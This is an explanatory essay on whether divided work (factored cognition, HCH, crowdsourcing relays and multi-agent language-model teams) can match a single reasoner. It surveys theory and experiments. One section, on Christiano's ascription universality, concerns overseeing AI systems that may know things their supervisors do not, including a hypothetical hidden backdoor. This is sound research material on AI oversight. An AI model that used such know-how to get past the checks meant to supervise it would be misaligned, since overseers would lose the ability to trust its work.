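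Byrnes's laser project could be a chain like this, if each answer about one part of the device raises a question about another. Nobody has to know everything to follow such a chain, and each brief can be tiny. But the questions have to be answered one after another, so extra workers cannot shorten the wait. If each round takes a new worker 15 minutes, ten rounds take two and a half hours. A lead agent that writes all its briefs at the start and only collects reports at the end cannot follow the chain, unless one brief happens to contain nearly everything.

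### The same limits in teams of language models

Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, worked out what these ideas imply for teams of transformers. They split an input of N symbols equally among w agents. They then counted the total work, the messages, and the time, meaning the longest chain of steps that must happen in order. Three kinds of task behave differently:

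| Task | Example | Time | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Find the value stored under a given key | Constant | Constant |
| State tracking | Is the number of 1s in a list odd or even? | About N/w + log w | Grow with the number of agents |
| k-hop lookup | Who is the boss of the friend of George? | Grows with the number of hops, however many agents there are | Grow with the number of hops |

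Teams gain most in state tracking. To count the 1s in a list of a million bits, a thousand agents can each take a thousand bits, then add their counts in pairs until one total remains, which takes about ten more rounds. The whole count takes roughly 1,010 steps instead of a million. In k-hop lookup, which is much like pointer chasing, more agents let the team hold more facts but don't make it faster in the worst case.

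Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also proved two limits that apply to every task. One agent can reproduce any team's work with about the same total effort, as long as its context is large enough to hold everything. If a team never needs more than a fixed number of messages, however long the input, one agent can do the task in a fixed number of steps. Dividing the work can therefore save time only if the agents communicate more as the input grows.

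Agents who each see only part of the input can sometimes do better than agents who each see all of it. One example is the task of deciding whether a list of bits contains an odd number of 1s. With one agent per bit, a team that combines its counts always gets the right answer, in a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. The alternative is a group of voters who each read the entire list, reason briefly and vote. If the voters get no more time than the team, the number of voters needed grows exponentially in some power of the length. Each voter sees the whole problem but doesn't have time to work through it, while the team gets the answer by passing on partial results. For this task, deciding well doesn't require one mind that holds all the parts.

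Tests on Llama 3.3 70B, with Meta's smaller 8B model as a check, broadly agreed with the theory. In a search for one fact planted in a long document, voting got worse as the document grew, while agents that each read one piece stayed accurate. On k-hop questions, agents that looked up one fact per round generally beat voters, and their lead grew as the chains got longer, though voting sometimes won at four hops. The researchers wrote the communication rules themselves, so the tests do not show whether agents could have found good rules. They warned that when many workers report to a single manager, the overload moves to the manager, and suggested summarising in stages instead.

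### Who chooses the intermediate steps

In some problems, no small part of the input contains a clue to the answer. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure of this called globality. It is the smallest number of pieces of the input that, along with a count of how often each symbol occurs, give any useful information about the answer.

The main example from Abbe and colleagues is a network that forms either one ring of 2n points or two separate rings of n points each. The task is to tell whether a path connects two marked points. Any n − 1 links look the same in both cases, so someone who sees fewer than n links can do no better than guess. This is an especially clear case of the premise that decisions depend on interactions between parts. The researchers trained small transformers, with 10 to 85 million adjustable numbers each, on this task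 from scratch. The training they needed rose steeply with the size of the rings, and the smallest model failed once n reached 7.

They then trained a model to write down the path one point at a time, starting from one marked point and stopping when it reached the other or returned to the start. Each step depended on only about three pieces of text, and the model learned the task easily. So a problem that is as global as possible when solved all at once can be almost entirely local when solved in steps.

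Abbe and colleagues, rather than the model, chose those steps, knowing how to solve the problem, and their theory suggests that this was essential. They conjectured that extra room for intermediate steps does not help a model if nobody shows it what to write there, and proved this for one version of the ring problem under technical assumptions. They also noted that the steps could in theory imitate a Turing machine, but this too requires someone with full knowledge of the desired computation. The results are about small models trained from scratch, so they apply to large pretrained models mainly where a problem is new to everyone.

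One of their experiments suggests that a worker can do worse when it sees more of the earlier work. A model trained on paths of 6 steps failed on paths of 12 when it could look back at every earlier step. When the researchers hid everything but the question and the latest step, the model could follow the longer paths. A similar change let a model trained to add numbers of up to 10 digits add 18-digit numbers. This works when the latest step contains everything that matters from the earlier ones, and someone who takes over a research project from another person's notes can rarely be sure that the notes do.

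### When splitting a long document pays

A full-context reasoner also makes mistakes, and for language models these tend to increase with the length of the input. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, compared the two sources of trouble. They considered a system that cuts a long text into chunks, gives one to each worker, and has a manager combine the answers. The share of the ideal score that the system keeps is a product of three numbers:

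share kept = task × aggregation × model

The task number is the share of the ideal score the system would keep if the manager and every worker did their jobs perfectly, so it shows how much is lost by dividing the text. The aggregation number accounts for the manager's mistakes and the model number for the workers'. If the three were 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8, for example, multiplying them shows that the system would keep about 68% of the ideal score. Dividing the text would then be worthwhile if a single model that read everything kept less than that.

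Xu and colleagues proved that if a single model's losses grow faster than in proportion to the length of the text, while those of a system that divides the text among several models grow at most in proportion, the divided system will do better beyond some length, even if its models are weaker. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, so the result's usefulness depends on how often they hold. They tested five models from 2024, including GPT-4o, on six tasks with inputs of 128,000 tokens. Simple retrieval worked about equally well for most ways of splitting the text. For summarising, answering questions and tasks such as finding the fifth-largest number in a list, splitting the text into chunks generally worked at least as well as reading it all at once.

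Splitting a long script among workers failed when the task was to work out the name of a masked character. The clues depend on one another across the whole text, and the workers' reports left out too much of what connected them. The paper calls this the silo effect. Better workers can't fix it, because the information is lost when the text is divided. Of the results in these experiments, this one most clearly supports the premise that an understanding of the whole problem does not fit in short messages. The other results are more likely to become outdated, since a model that stays accurate over longer inputs gains less from having them split into chunks.

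In the number task, success depends heavily on the instructions given to the workers. Suppose the system has to find the second-smallest number in a list, and one worker gets 2, 3 and 9 while another gets 5, 7 and 8. If each returns the second-smallest number in its chunk, the manager receives 3 and 7 and cannot tell that the answer is 3. Each worker has to return its two smallest numbers. In the experiments, a planner, itself a language model, rewrote the instructions to do this and revised them after seeing errors on sample cases. This gave clearly better results than fixed instructions. The planner had to understand how the pieces of the answer fit together, but it did not need to read the whole list. It therefore needed less understanding than the standing objection would require, although few research problems come with sample cases whose answers are already known.

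### Whether a divided system knows what its rivals know

All these results concern questions that somebody has already asked. Iterated amplification needs more, because the group of workers has to supervise a model that may have learned things nobody thought to ask about. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tried to define the property the group would need, which he called "ascription universality". Roughly, a question-answering system such as HCH has this property if it is better informed than any computation somewhat smaller than itself.

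We can find out what the system believes by asking it. A rival computation may not answer questions, so an observer has to infer its beliefs from what it does. A chess program's moves, for example, may imply that it considers a certain position won for Black. Christiano's test is whether the observer would still care about the rival's beliefs after hearing the system's. In symbols, the system dominates the rival if, for every quantity X,

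E[X | Φ] = E[A(X) | Φ]

where E is the observer's expectation, A(X) is the system's estimate of X, and Φ is any simple fact about what the system and the rival believe. An observer who learned that the two disagreed would side with the system every time. Suppose the rival proposes a design for a computer with a hidden backdoor that would really work. A universal system would know about the backdoor. The definition does not require any single worker to know about it, so it leaves room for a group to have a grasp of the problem that none of its members has.

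Christiano thought some rivals would be fairly easy to match. If a program draws conclusions from a few axioms, HCH can follow the same deductions, check that the axioms explain past observations, and come to trust them. If a program simulates a room atom by atom, HCH also has to work out which atoms make up the people in it. He was more worried about methods that work well for no reason anyone can give. In one of his examples, a method fills a large table with numbers according to mathematical constraints and reads a forecast from one cell. The other cells may also contain accurate information about the world, but HCH would have to guess what each one refers to.

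The definition also creates a problem for short briefs. People can use some of their knowledge and skill only when they see a lot of material at once. A system that limits what each person sees loses this ability, so it fails the test for any observer who has that knowledge. Christiano wanted to limit inputs anyway, because he expected people to behave badly if they could receive arbitrarily complicated ones. He tentatively proposed judging the system from the viewpoint of a less informed observer and arguing that this is good enough.

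One commenter saw no reason to trust such an observer. In reply, Christiano compared this trust to learning that you would expect good results from an AI system if you did not know much chemistry. He thought you should be "pretty happy" with that, even though the system might cause a disaster that a chemist could have foreseen. He regarded the definition as preliminary and did not prove that HCH meets it, even with generous briefs.

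## Experiments with people who saw only part of a task

Theory shows that small steps can add up to any computation, but not whether people can find useful steps while they work. Ought began testing this with volunteers in 2018. Crowdsourcing researchers, who study how to divide work among strangers on the internet, had already run their own experiments for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

### Ten minutes each on a programming problem

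From September to November 2018, Ought ran a relay on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require a short computer program. One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player received the problem, a document for notes and a code editor. After ten minutes, a second player who had seen none of this work took over the notes and the code. The chain ended when somebody computed the right answer, which the website could check.

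One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. In the relay, 103 programmers started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four.

This result is weaker evidence against divided work than it seems, because the players had little time per problem. Dividing 48 hours among 40 problems gives an average of 72 minutes each, or about seven turns, and some of the problems would have taken a single player longer than that. The time was also divided very unevenly. Five players or fewer worked on each of fifteen problems, for 50 minutes at most, while 41 players spent nearly seven hours on another. Players dropped many of the 36 unsolved problems early. In another of the failures, the final answer was wrong only in the eighth decimal place.

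The 41-player chain is more informative. The puzzle was to count the numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and whose neighbouring digits always differ by one. The players' program kept a row of true-or-false marks to record which digits a number had used, and one line wrongly set the mark for the first digit to false. The mistake remained when the last player finished, and it probably contributed to the failure. Programmers who work alone make such mistakes too, but finding one usually requires understanding both the problem and the code, and ten minutes was hardly enough for either.

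One participant later said that the most useful turns began with notes that ended in a clear next step. On a problem about prime numbers, earlier players had worked out that the program needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. A newcomer could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. The worst turns began with ten pages of notes on everything anyone had tried and no suggestion of what to do next. In a few cases the participant spent the whole turn reading.

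Someone who saw only part of a task could contribute a lot once somebody had found a self-contained piece of work. Finding such a piece took more understanding than doing it, and players had to learn to spend time on the search. According to Ought, most people needed several attempts before they stopped trying to get as far as possible and started making things easier for the next player. They restated the problem more simply, wrote tests for the finished parts, and listed which tasks were ready to start and which were still vague. Some used square brackets and strikethrough to mark notes that later players could skip.

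Ought concluded only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in a relay than alone. It had not run a proper comparison with people working alone, and some players could not have solved these problems in any arrangement. Most players were strangers to each other, so they could not be sure that the code they inherited was correct. The organisers could not tell whether the puzzles, the teams or the software caused the poor performance, so the result is weak evidence for Wentworth's view that people are bad at dividing intellectual work.

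### Reading questions in 90-second pieces

Ought's other app, Mosaic, used a tree instead of a relay. Each participant saw one sub-question at a time and could answer it or split it further, giving each new piece part of a time budget. Over two months Ought held seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten people from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. In all but one session they worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, usually with 90 seconds for each piece.

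A question that one person could answer in 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours. That is 6 to 24 times as long, without counting the number of people involved. Training by iterated amplification could still work despite a slowdown of this size. The groups finished only a few of the questions they attempted, though Ought thought they could have finished many or all with more time. Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and that the sessions had probably not reached the hard part.

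Some of the delay came from the rules. Participants given 90 seconds worked frantically, and Ought came to prefer limits on text, such as 400 characters of input and 400 of output. It also added "oracles", people with full background information and no time limit, who directly answered the sub-questions that seemed least in doubt. This left the group more time for the uncertain parts of the tree. However, an oracle has the full context, so a tree that succeeds with oracles is evidence for factored cognition only if Ought guessed correctly which branches were easy.

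### Judging an argument one step at a time

In its next published experiment, Ought (2020) gave the hardest part of the job to people who had read everything. Workers who saw only part of the task just had to judge the pieces.

An expert employed by Ought read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then built the best case for the claim, even if it was false, from a few subclaims and short quotes supporting each. A second expert chose quotes to undermine the case. Each judge saw only one step and did not see the review. Some judged how well the quotes supported one subclaim, and others judged whether the main claim would follow if all the subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step, and the method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

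For comparison, some judges saw the claim alone and others saw it with a few quotes but no subclaims. Ought set the pass marks so that each method would accept as many true claims as possible, while more than 80% of the claims it accepted would be true.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
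| The claim with quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step each of an argument with subclaims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Judges who saw the claim alone were guessing. Judges who each saw one step did better as a group and accepted only one false claim, but they rejected more than half of the true ones. This modest result is uncertain, because Ought chose the pass marks after seeing the data, and with other settings accuracy for the longer arguments fell as low as 55%. Different judges also often gave very different estimates for the same step, and there were too few claims to show whether subclaims helped at all.

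The individual mistakes are more useful than the totals. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotes used to support it were "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, which anyone who read the whole review could have worked out because one of them had finished college. But the evidence was scattered across the review, and the opposing expert could quote only 200 characters of it.

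Another claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited by the film's artistic view of history rather than its political statement. The judges did not notice that the subclaims failed to support the full claim. The opposing expert could not point this out because the rules allowed only quotes, and missing evidence cannot be quoted.

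Some true claims failed because their support was spread across a long passage. A review of a film about a woman named Ruth described the insults she puts up with, including a stranger in a bar spoiling the plot of her new book. The whole paragraph makes the film sound good, but no single sentence is much evidence of the film's quality.

Letting the opposing expert write an explanation might fix the mistake about China. Ought proposed this rule change but had not yet tried it. The review of Ruth's film is a harder case, and it fits the premise that an understanding of the whole cannot always be put into a short brief. Ought expected larger trees to help, since more workers could examine more of the passage. But the experts who had read the entire review also made mistakes. At one setting that Ought studied closely, the method wrongly rejected 12 true claims, and in 8 of those cases these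 experts had made errors in building the argument.

The claims were also easy. They were about reviews that fit on a page, and the experts picked claims that suited small arguments. A careful reader could check most of them in a few minutes.

### Articles by writers with no overall view

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University got a much better result in 2016 with the Knowledge Accelerator, a system that has strangers research and write an article together. The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and none of them had an overall view of the article. Their articles answered 11 questions, such as how to unclog a bathroom drain, what to do about a solid yellow light on a PlayStation 3, and where to go on day trips from Barcelona.

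*Big Thinking in Small Pieces* (Spice, 2016), the university's account of the project, reports that paid reviewers rated the articles significantly higher than competing web pages, including the top five Google results and some pages by well-known experts. The exceptions were travel questions, probably because travel websites already put a lot of money and effort into their advice. *Research Project Mixes Humans and Machines for Better Crowdsourcing* (Campus Technology, 2016) reports that there were two such exceptions and that the reviewers also came from Mechanical Turk. Each article cost about $100. Niki Kittur, one of the researchers, thought a simple list might cost much less, so much of the money apparently went on making the pieces read as one article.

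In earlier systems, a human supervisor usually set the outline before anyone had learned much about the subject. The Knowledge Accelerator used software to sort what the workers found, build an outline from it and assign the next tasks. In effect, the software kept a shared record of the article's structure, which let the group change its plan without a lead writer.

In *Alloy*, Chang, Kittur and Hahn start from a common problem with divided work. When people sort small batches of text separately, their categories often clash. A worker who happens to see similar items makes the categories too narrow, while one who sees very different items makes them too broad. In one earlier project, workers sorting colours ended up with "green" and "seafoam green" as separate top-level categories, as well as "pastels", which overlapped with both.

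Alloy's remedy was to let each worker explore the entire collection a little at a time:

1. The worker sees four random snippets and can swap any of them for another until all four seem to belong in different parts of the answer.
2. The worker highlights a few words in each snippet that capture its topic.
3. The software searches the whole collection for those words, and the worker marks which of the results match.

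The software learned from these choices how to group most of the remaining snippets. Other workers then merged duplicate categories and sorted whatever was left.

These workers each saw only part of the collection, but they could query a shared record instead of relying on a fixed brief. Nobody had to hold the whole collection in mind, although each worker needed some sense of its range. *Crowdlines* (Luther, Hahn and colleagues, 2015) had reported a similar result for online workers who outlined a topic from several sources. They worked faster and better when they saw more context and had fewer instructions about structure. They also produced better outlines when they worked in parallel and the results were merged than when they passed an outline from one worker to the next, which is evidence against relays for this sort of job.

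Writing a how-to article is research in the everyday sense, since someone has to find sources, decide which to trust and organise the results. But it makes few of the demands that the standing objection is about, because the answers already existed on the web and most of the tips were independent of one another. When tips do interact, dividing the work could be dangerous. For example, an article might recommend a chemical drain cleaner in one section and a plunger in the next, without warning that using the plunger straight after the chemical could splash it on the user. Reviewers who compare articles for general quality could easily miss the missing warning. The experiment is good evidence that a group can organise scattered information without a lead writer, but it hardly tests whether the group can answer a new question that spans several sections.

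### Clues in different documents

A mystery is a better test of whether a group can connect facts, because a clue in one document may make sense only to someone who has read another. In *CrowdIA*, Li, Luther and North (2018) divided detective work into five steps. Some workers picked out the relevant documents, others extracted facts from them, and a third group tagged each fact with the suspect or place it pointed to. Workers then compared the candidates in a knockout tournament, and the last two workers wrote and checked the solution. Each worker did one piece of one step and was given a short statement of what the group was trying to find out.

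Five workers with three documents worked out which of three girls had trampled a flowerbed. A group of 76 with nine documents solved a murder mystery in the style of the board game Clue. In the third mystery, which came from a training exercise for intelligence analysts, 135 workers had 13 documents about four terrorists with a bomb and had to find the target. The answer was the New York Stock Exchange, but it lost the final round by one vote to North Bergen, New Jersey, where the terrorists were storing the explosives.

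Li and colleagues blamed the second step, where nobody extracted the fact that one of the terrorists worked at the target. The job was a cover, so it looked innocent to someone reading about it early in the investigation. Byrnes had described the same difficulty with briefs.

In an earlier trial, individuals worked through the same five steps alone, and everyone who tried the hard mystery went back to revise their first steps after reaching the end. The crowd's version ran only forwards. Li and colleagues designed a way to send questions back to earlier steps but left it for later work. The crowd's near miss may therefore have had as much to do with the one-way procedure as with the small pieces.

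Outside knowledge did not always help. Two workers tagged a message about a meeting at 9:00 on April 30 with "Tel Aviv", and one of them named a restaurant there. A real suicide bombing had taken place at that restaurant on April 30, 2003, the date of the fictional attack, but it had nothing to do with the case.

*Dropping the Baton* (Li, Manns and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up with 325 workers, studied how such errors start and spread. It used a version of the same mystery and varied how much each worker saw, from a single item to everything in their step. None of the groups that depended on one another's results found the stock exchange.

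Some errors occurred because workers saw too little of the material. They discarded two documents as irrelevant because these mentioned terrorists only under false names, and the real names were in a different document. Other errors were unrelated to how the task was divided. One worker dismissed the stock exchange because there was "not a lot of mention" of it, and another explained a rating with the single word "goode". Mistakes usually carried over into later steps, and badly written notes caused more mistakes there. But Li and colleagues also found that later workers dropped some irrelevant material because they could not connect it to anything they knew about the attack.

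The group whose workers saw everything in their step also failed. More context does not help much if people have neither the time nor the motivation to absorb it. Each of those workers still did only one step, for about the minimum wage, so this was not a test of someone reasoning with the full context. The mystery is also hard for a single analyst, even a committed one, so the crowds' failure does not show that someone with the whole file would have done better.

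### Work that changes the plan

In all of these crowd systems, the researchers set the sequence of steps before the work began. *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein, 2018) argues that such fixed sequences constrain complex work. *Flash Organizations*, an earlier paper by Valentine, Retelny and colleagues in the same Stanford group, explains that a sequence of small tasks works only when the goal is so simple and modular that someone can lay out the whole path in advance.

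Complex projects often lack such a path. In a practical example of pointer chasing, the transit planners might discover in their second month that the cheapest route crosses a flood plain, which makes half of their cost questions pointless and raises new ones about drainage. A worker assigned to estimate the price of track would keep estimating it.

Letting workers change the plan does not by itself solve the problem. Li and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, note that novice workers failed when they had to adapt someone else's plan. Valentine and colleagues at Stanford instead used the ordinary tools of organisations, arranging online workers into roles, teams and hierarchies that could change as the work went on. This arrangement is closer to a team under a lead agent than to a tree of isolated workers.

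The objection to fixed plans doesn't apply to HCH in general, because workers in HCH can ask more questions after reading the first answers, and so can change the plan at every level of the tree. The crowd experiments don't show whether workers who see only a small part of the problem would improve the plan.

### From people to AI models

Even as tests of people, the experiments were small. The Ought relay and the seven Mosaic sessions add up to about 98 hours, or two and a half working weeks for one person. The participants were still learning how to divide work when the trials ended, while a lone programmer has had years of practice working alone. None of the tasks required anyone to decide which problem was worth solving, and all except the how-to articles had answers that somebody already knew.

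Many of the failures came from human limits that AI models do not share, such as slow reading and low effort, so those failures are weak evidence about AI models. A model can read ten pages of notes in seconds, so the worst turns of the relay would have gone differently. It does not get frantic with 90 seconds left, and, as Shah pointed out, every copy can start with the same procedure.

Failures caused by missing information should carry over much better. If a document refers to a wanted terrorist by an unfamiliar name, a brilliant worker who sees only that document has no more evidence of his identity than a careless one. The brilliant worker might suspect an alias, but can check only if the system lets workers search the other documents or send a question back. The same is true of mistakes caused by the 200-character limit on quotes about the film activists. These mistakes resemble the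 silo effect that Xu and colleagues found in language models.

Success with people may not carry over to models either. Ought's judges and the CrowdIA workers made many mistakes, and combining several people's answers removed some of them. This works best when people make different mistakes, but ten copies of one model might all wrongly discard the same document.

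## Comparisons of one AI agent with a team of agents

Researchers can test divided work more cleanly with AI models than with groups of people. They can compare one model with a team of its copies, giving both the same tools and the same amount of computation.

### Six kinds of task, five ways to organise the work

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the simplest team, three agents worked in isolation and a final step joined their outputs without checking them. Another team had a lead agent that checked the work of three others and could send them back to do more work. A debating team had no lead, and its three agents argued until they reached a consensus. A hybrid team had a lead agent but also let the workers message each other.

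There were six sets of tasks. One model was unavailable for two of them, which left 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement. Every arrangement had the same budget of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per attempt on average.

| Tasks | Single agent's score | Change with isolated agents | Change with a lead agent and workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
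| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Fixing bugs in software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

The changes are relative, so +80.8% means the score rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. The average change across all teams and tasks was −0.3%.

Records of the runs suggest why the results differ so much. On financial questions, one worker could look at regulation and news while another read company filings and a third assessed operations. A single agent went through the same kinds of sources one at a time and covered less. Even the isolated agents, which nobody directed or checked, did 57% better than a single agent, so the gain probably came largely from covering more material.

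The Minecraft tasks are short sequences in which each step depends on the one before. To craft a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks on the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A team under a lead agent assigned the recipe lookup to one worker, an inventory check to a second and the crafting to a third, although every agent could already see the inventory. Their messages used up tokens they needed for thinking. Across all the tasks, the hybrid team averaged 44 turns and the single agent 7, so with equal token budgets the hybrid team had about a sixth as many tokens per turn as the single agent.

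These losses are good evidence against requiring a team for a task with a fixed order of steps. They are weaker evidence for the standing objection, because the workers in the wall example had an overview but too little to do. A lead agent free to do the job itself would have avoided most of the waste.

Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models in teams that searched the web. With all three companies' models, teams with a weak lead and strong workers beat teams with a strong lead and weak workers, by two to five percentage points. If the lead's grasp of the whole question were what limited the teams, the strong leads should have won. Differences that small could be chance with only 100 questions, but they don't support the objection.

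### What the threshold and the error figures mean

Extra agents tended to hurt once a single agent scored above about 45%. An agent that is usually right leaves few mistakes for the others to correct, but coordinating them takes just as much work. On the software and command-line tasks, this pattern held for 15 of the 16 pairings of a model with a task set.

The 45% threshold is best treated as a rule of thumb, because the table contains exceptions and the statistical support is weaker than it first appears. The team with a lead agent did much worse than a single agent on command-line tasks, where the single agent scored only 34.4%. On office tasks, where the single agent scored 62.9%, the debating team still did 5.6% better. The threshold comes from one term in a regression. That term was significant (p = 0.004) until Kim and colleagues allowed for the fact that results on the same set of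 tasks are not independent, which raised the p-value to 0.105.

The study's "error amplification" figures are 17.2 for isolated agents and 4.4 for a team whose lead checks the results. They are estimates of how much extra work failures between agents caused, based on the tokens in each run's records. They do not mean that isolated agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Isolated agents failed 63.0% of the time, about 1.2 times the 53.4% rate for single agents, and teams with a lead agent failed 53.7% of the time. Error amplification did not significantly predict the scores once the regression included the other measures of coordination.

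The full 20-parameter regression accounts for about 37% of the variation in scores on held-out combinations (R² = 0.373). A four-parameter version, based on the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reaches 0.360, so the detailed measures of how the agents worked together add almost nothing to the prediction. The regression was better at ranking the arrangements, and it picked the best one for 87% of held-out combinations from the same six task sets.

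Kim and colleagues later tried three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on web searches. The regression predicted that the hybrid team would do best with all three, and was wrong each time. The best team scored between 48% and 50% with every model, while the single agents scored 45%, 36% and 34%. Teams still helped with the newer models, but least where the single agent was strongest.

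None of the six task sets involves open-ended research. The agents did not choose their problems, and each problem had a known answer, a set of software tests or some other fixed check of success.

### How much of the gain is extra computation

In June 2025, Anthropic reported a larger gain for its research system. A team of Claude Sonnet 4 workers led by Claude Opus 4 scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on the company's own set of research questions. One task was to list every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The lead agent divided the search among its workers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

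This comparison did not control for computation. Anthropic's engineers reported that a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, and wrote that teams work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem. In BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance.

The engineers also said the system did not suit tasks in which all the agents need the same context or in which their pieces depend heavily on one another, and they put most coding in this group. The standing objection is about much the same kind of work. Part of the trouble was that the lead agent had to wait for a whole batch of workers to finish. It could not redirect a worker mid-search, and the workers could not tell each other what they had found.

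With computation held equal, there is a general argument that a single agent should win. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, base it on a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let Y be the right answer, C the full context and M the messages that agents write from it. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I is the amount of information that one thing carries about another. Summarising cannot add information about the answer. As in the proof by Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, one agent with the full context could reproduce the team's work, so it can do at least as well if it uses that context perfectly.

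They tested this on questions that require several linked facts, with models from three families. At a budget of 5,000 thinking tokens, the average scores were:

| Arrangement | Does each worker get the whole question? | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Yes | 42.7% |
| Two debaters | Yes | 42.0% |
| Workers with different roles | Yes | 41.7% |
| Separate attempts and a judge | Yes | 41.1% |
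| Sub-questions answered in parallel | No | 39.6% |
| Steps answered in sequence | No | 38.6% |

The gaps are small, but the two teams that divided the question scored lowest. Tran and Kiela examined the step-by-step team's errors with one of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash. On 124 questions the single agent was right and the team was wrong, and in 23 of these the right answer appeared in the team's reasoning but was lost before the end. The team tended to drift from the question. This sometimes helped, since on another 72 questions the team was right and the single agent was wrong, usually after the team had considered more candidate answers.

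### When a short brief is an advantage

The theorem assumes that an agent makes perfect use of its context, but language models do not. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) collects the evidence. Modarressi and colleagues found that 11 of 13 models scored less than half as well on 32,000-token texts as on short ones. GPT-4o did better than most but still dropped from 99.3% to 69.7%. Du and colleagues found that accuracy falls with length even when the model has located the right passage. Sinha and colleagues found that mistakes already in a model's context make further mistakes more likely. An agent with a limited task and a short, accurate brief avoids much of this decline.

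Tran and Kiela tested the same idea by damaging the context. The single agent stayed ahead of the step-by-step team when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the team was clearly better when they replaced 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences on a similar topic hurt both but did not put the team ahead, so in this test extra length alone was not enough to make dividing the work better.

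Anchan and Sen use a simple model to compare a single agent with a relay of fresh agents. The single agent becomes less reliable with each step of a long task because its context keeps growing. The relay avoids this but loses something at every handoff. In their example, an agent reconciles a ledger, starting with 1,000 tokens of instructions and adding 400 for each transaction. A fresh agent fails on about 1% of transactions, while a single agent that carries the whole history fails about 5% of the time by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the 100th. Each handoff carries a 2% risk of losing something that matters.

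With these numbers, a single agent gets a whole ledger of 10 transactions right 84% of the time, against 75% for a relay that uses a new agent for every transaction. At 50 transactions, the relay succeeds 22% of the time and the single agent 6%. They are equally likely to succeed at about 22 transactions.

Those figures are invented, but Anchan and Sen also tested this with a real model. They measured how fast the model deteriorated and how much it lost at handoffs, and used these measurements to predict that a relay of agents taking five steps each would win on ledgers longer than about 10 steps. The relay won at 20, 50 and 100 steps, with a success rate within nine percentage points of the prediction each time. They did not test ledgers short enough for the single agent to win. The experiment also covered only one model and one task, and it is fairly clear what a handoff note for a ledger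 should contain.

A team's performance depends heavily on who divides the work. Anchan and Sen describe an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which six automated systems for organising agents nearly always did worse than asking one model several times and taking the most common answer, which often cost less than a tenth as much. Yet on one task with a lot of context, a division designed by an expert raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5, while the automated systems failed. So agents that each see only part of the context can do much better than one that sees all of it if the work is divided well, which in this case was done by a person who understood the task.

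### Clues that only one agent has

In all these experiments the single agent could, at least in principle, access everything the team could. Psychologists have long studied groups whose evidence is scattered, using "hidden profile" tasks in which the facts everyone knows favour a wrong answer and the facts that point to the right one are divided among the members. *Consilience* (2026), a paper on communication between AI agents, cites a review of such studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod. The review found that human groups spent much more time on facts they all had than on facts only one member had, and that they were less likely to find the right answer than groups in which every member had all the facts.

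Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tried 65 such tasks on groups of agents from 15 models. In one of them, four agents must decide where people should take shelter. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, and that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. They also know that North Hill has only a school with no privacy, and that a mudslide has blocked its walking trails. Each agent has one more fact:

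- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A huge fire is blocking the supply truck.

A person has to know about both the river and the dam to rule out the bridge, and about both the truck and the fire to rule out the tunnel. The right answer is North Hill, which people can still reach by its driveway.

After discussion, the groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for one agent with all the facts. This is a severe test, since Li and colleagues kept most of the tasks because GPT-4.1 could solve them with all the facts but not with only some. Human groups often failed too. On three of the tasks, they scored 38.5%, while groups of GPT-4.1 agents scored 23.3%.

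The agents could usually combine the facts once they had them. On a sample of 18 tasks, groups of GPT-4.1 agents scored 3.7%, but they scored 92.6% when the rules made every agent disclose all its facts in its first message. Without that rule, the agents agreed on the option favoured by the facts they all had, before the other facts came out. This problem was worse in larger groups. Discussion improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven.

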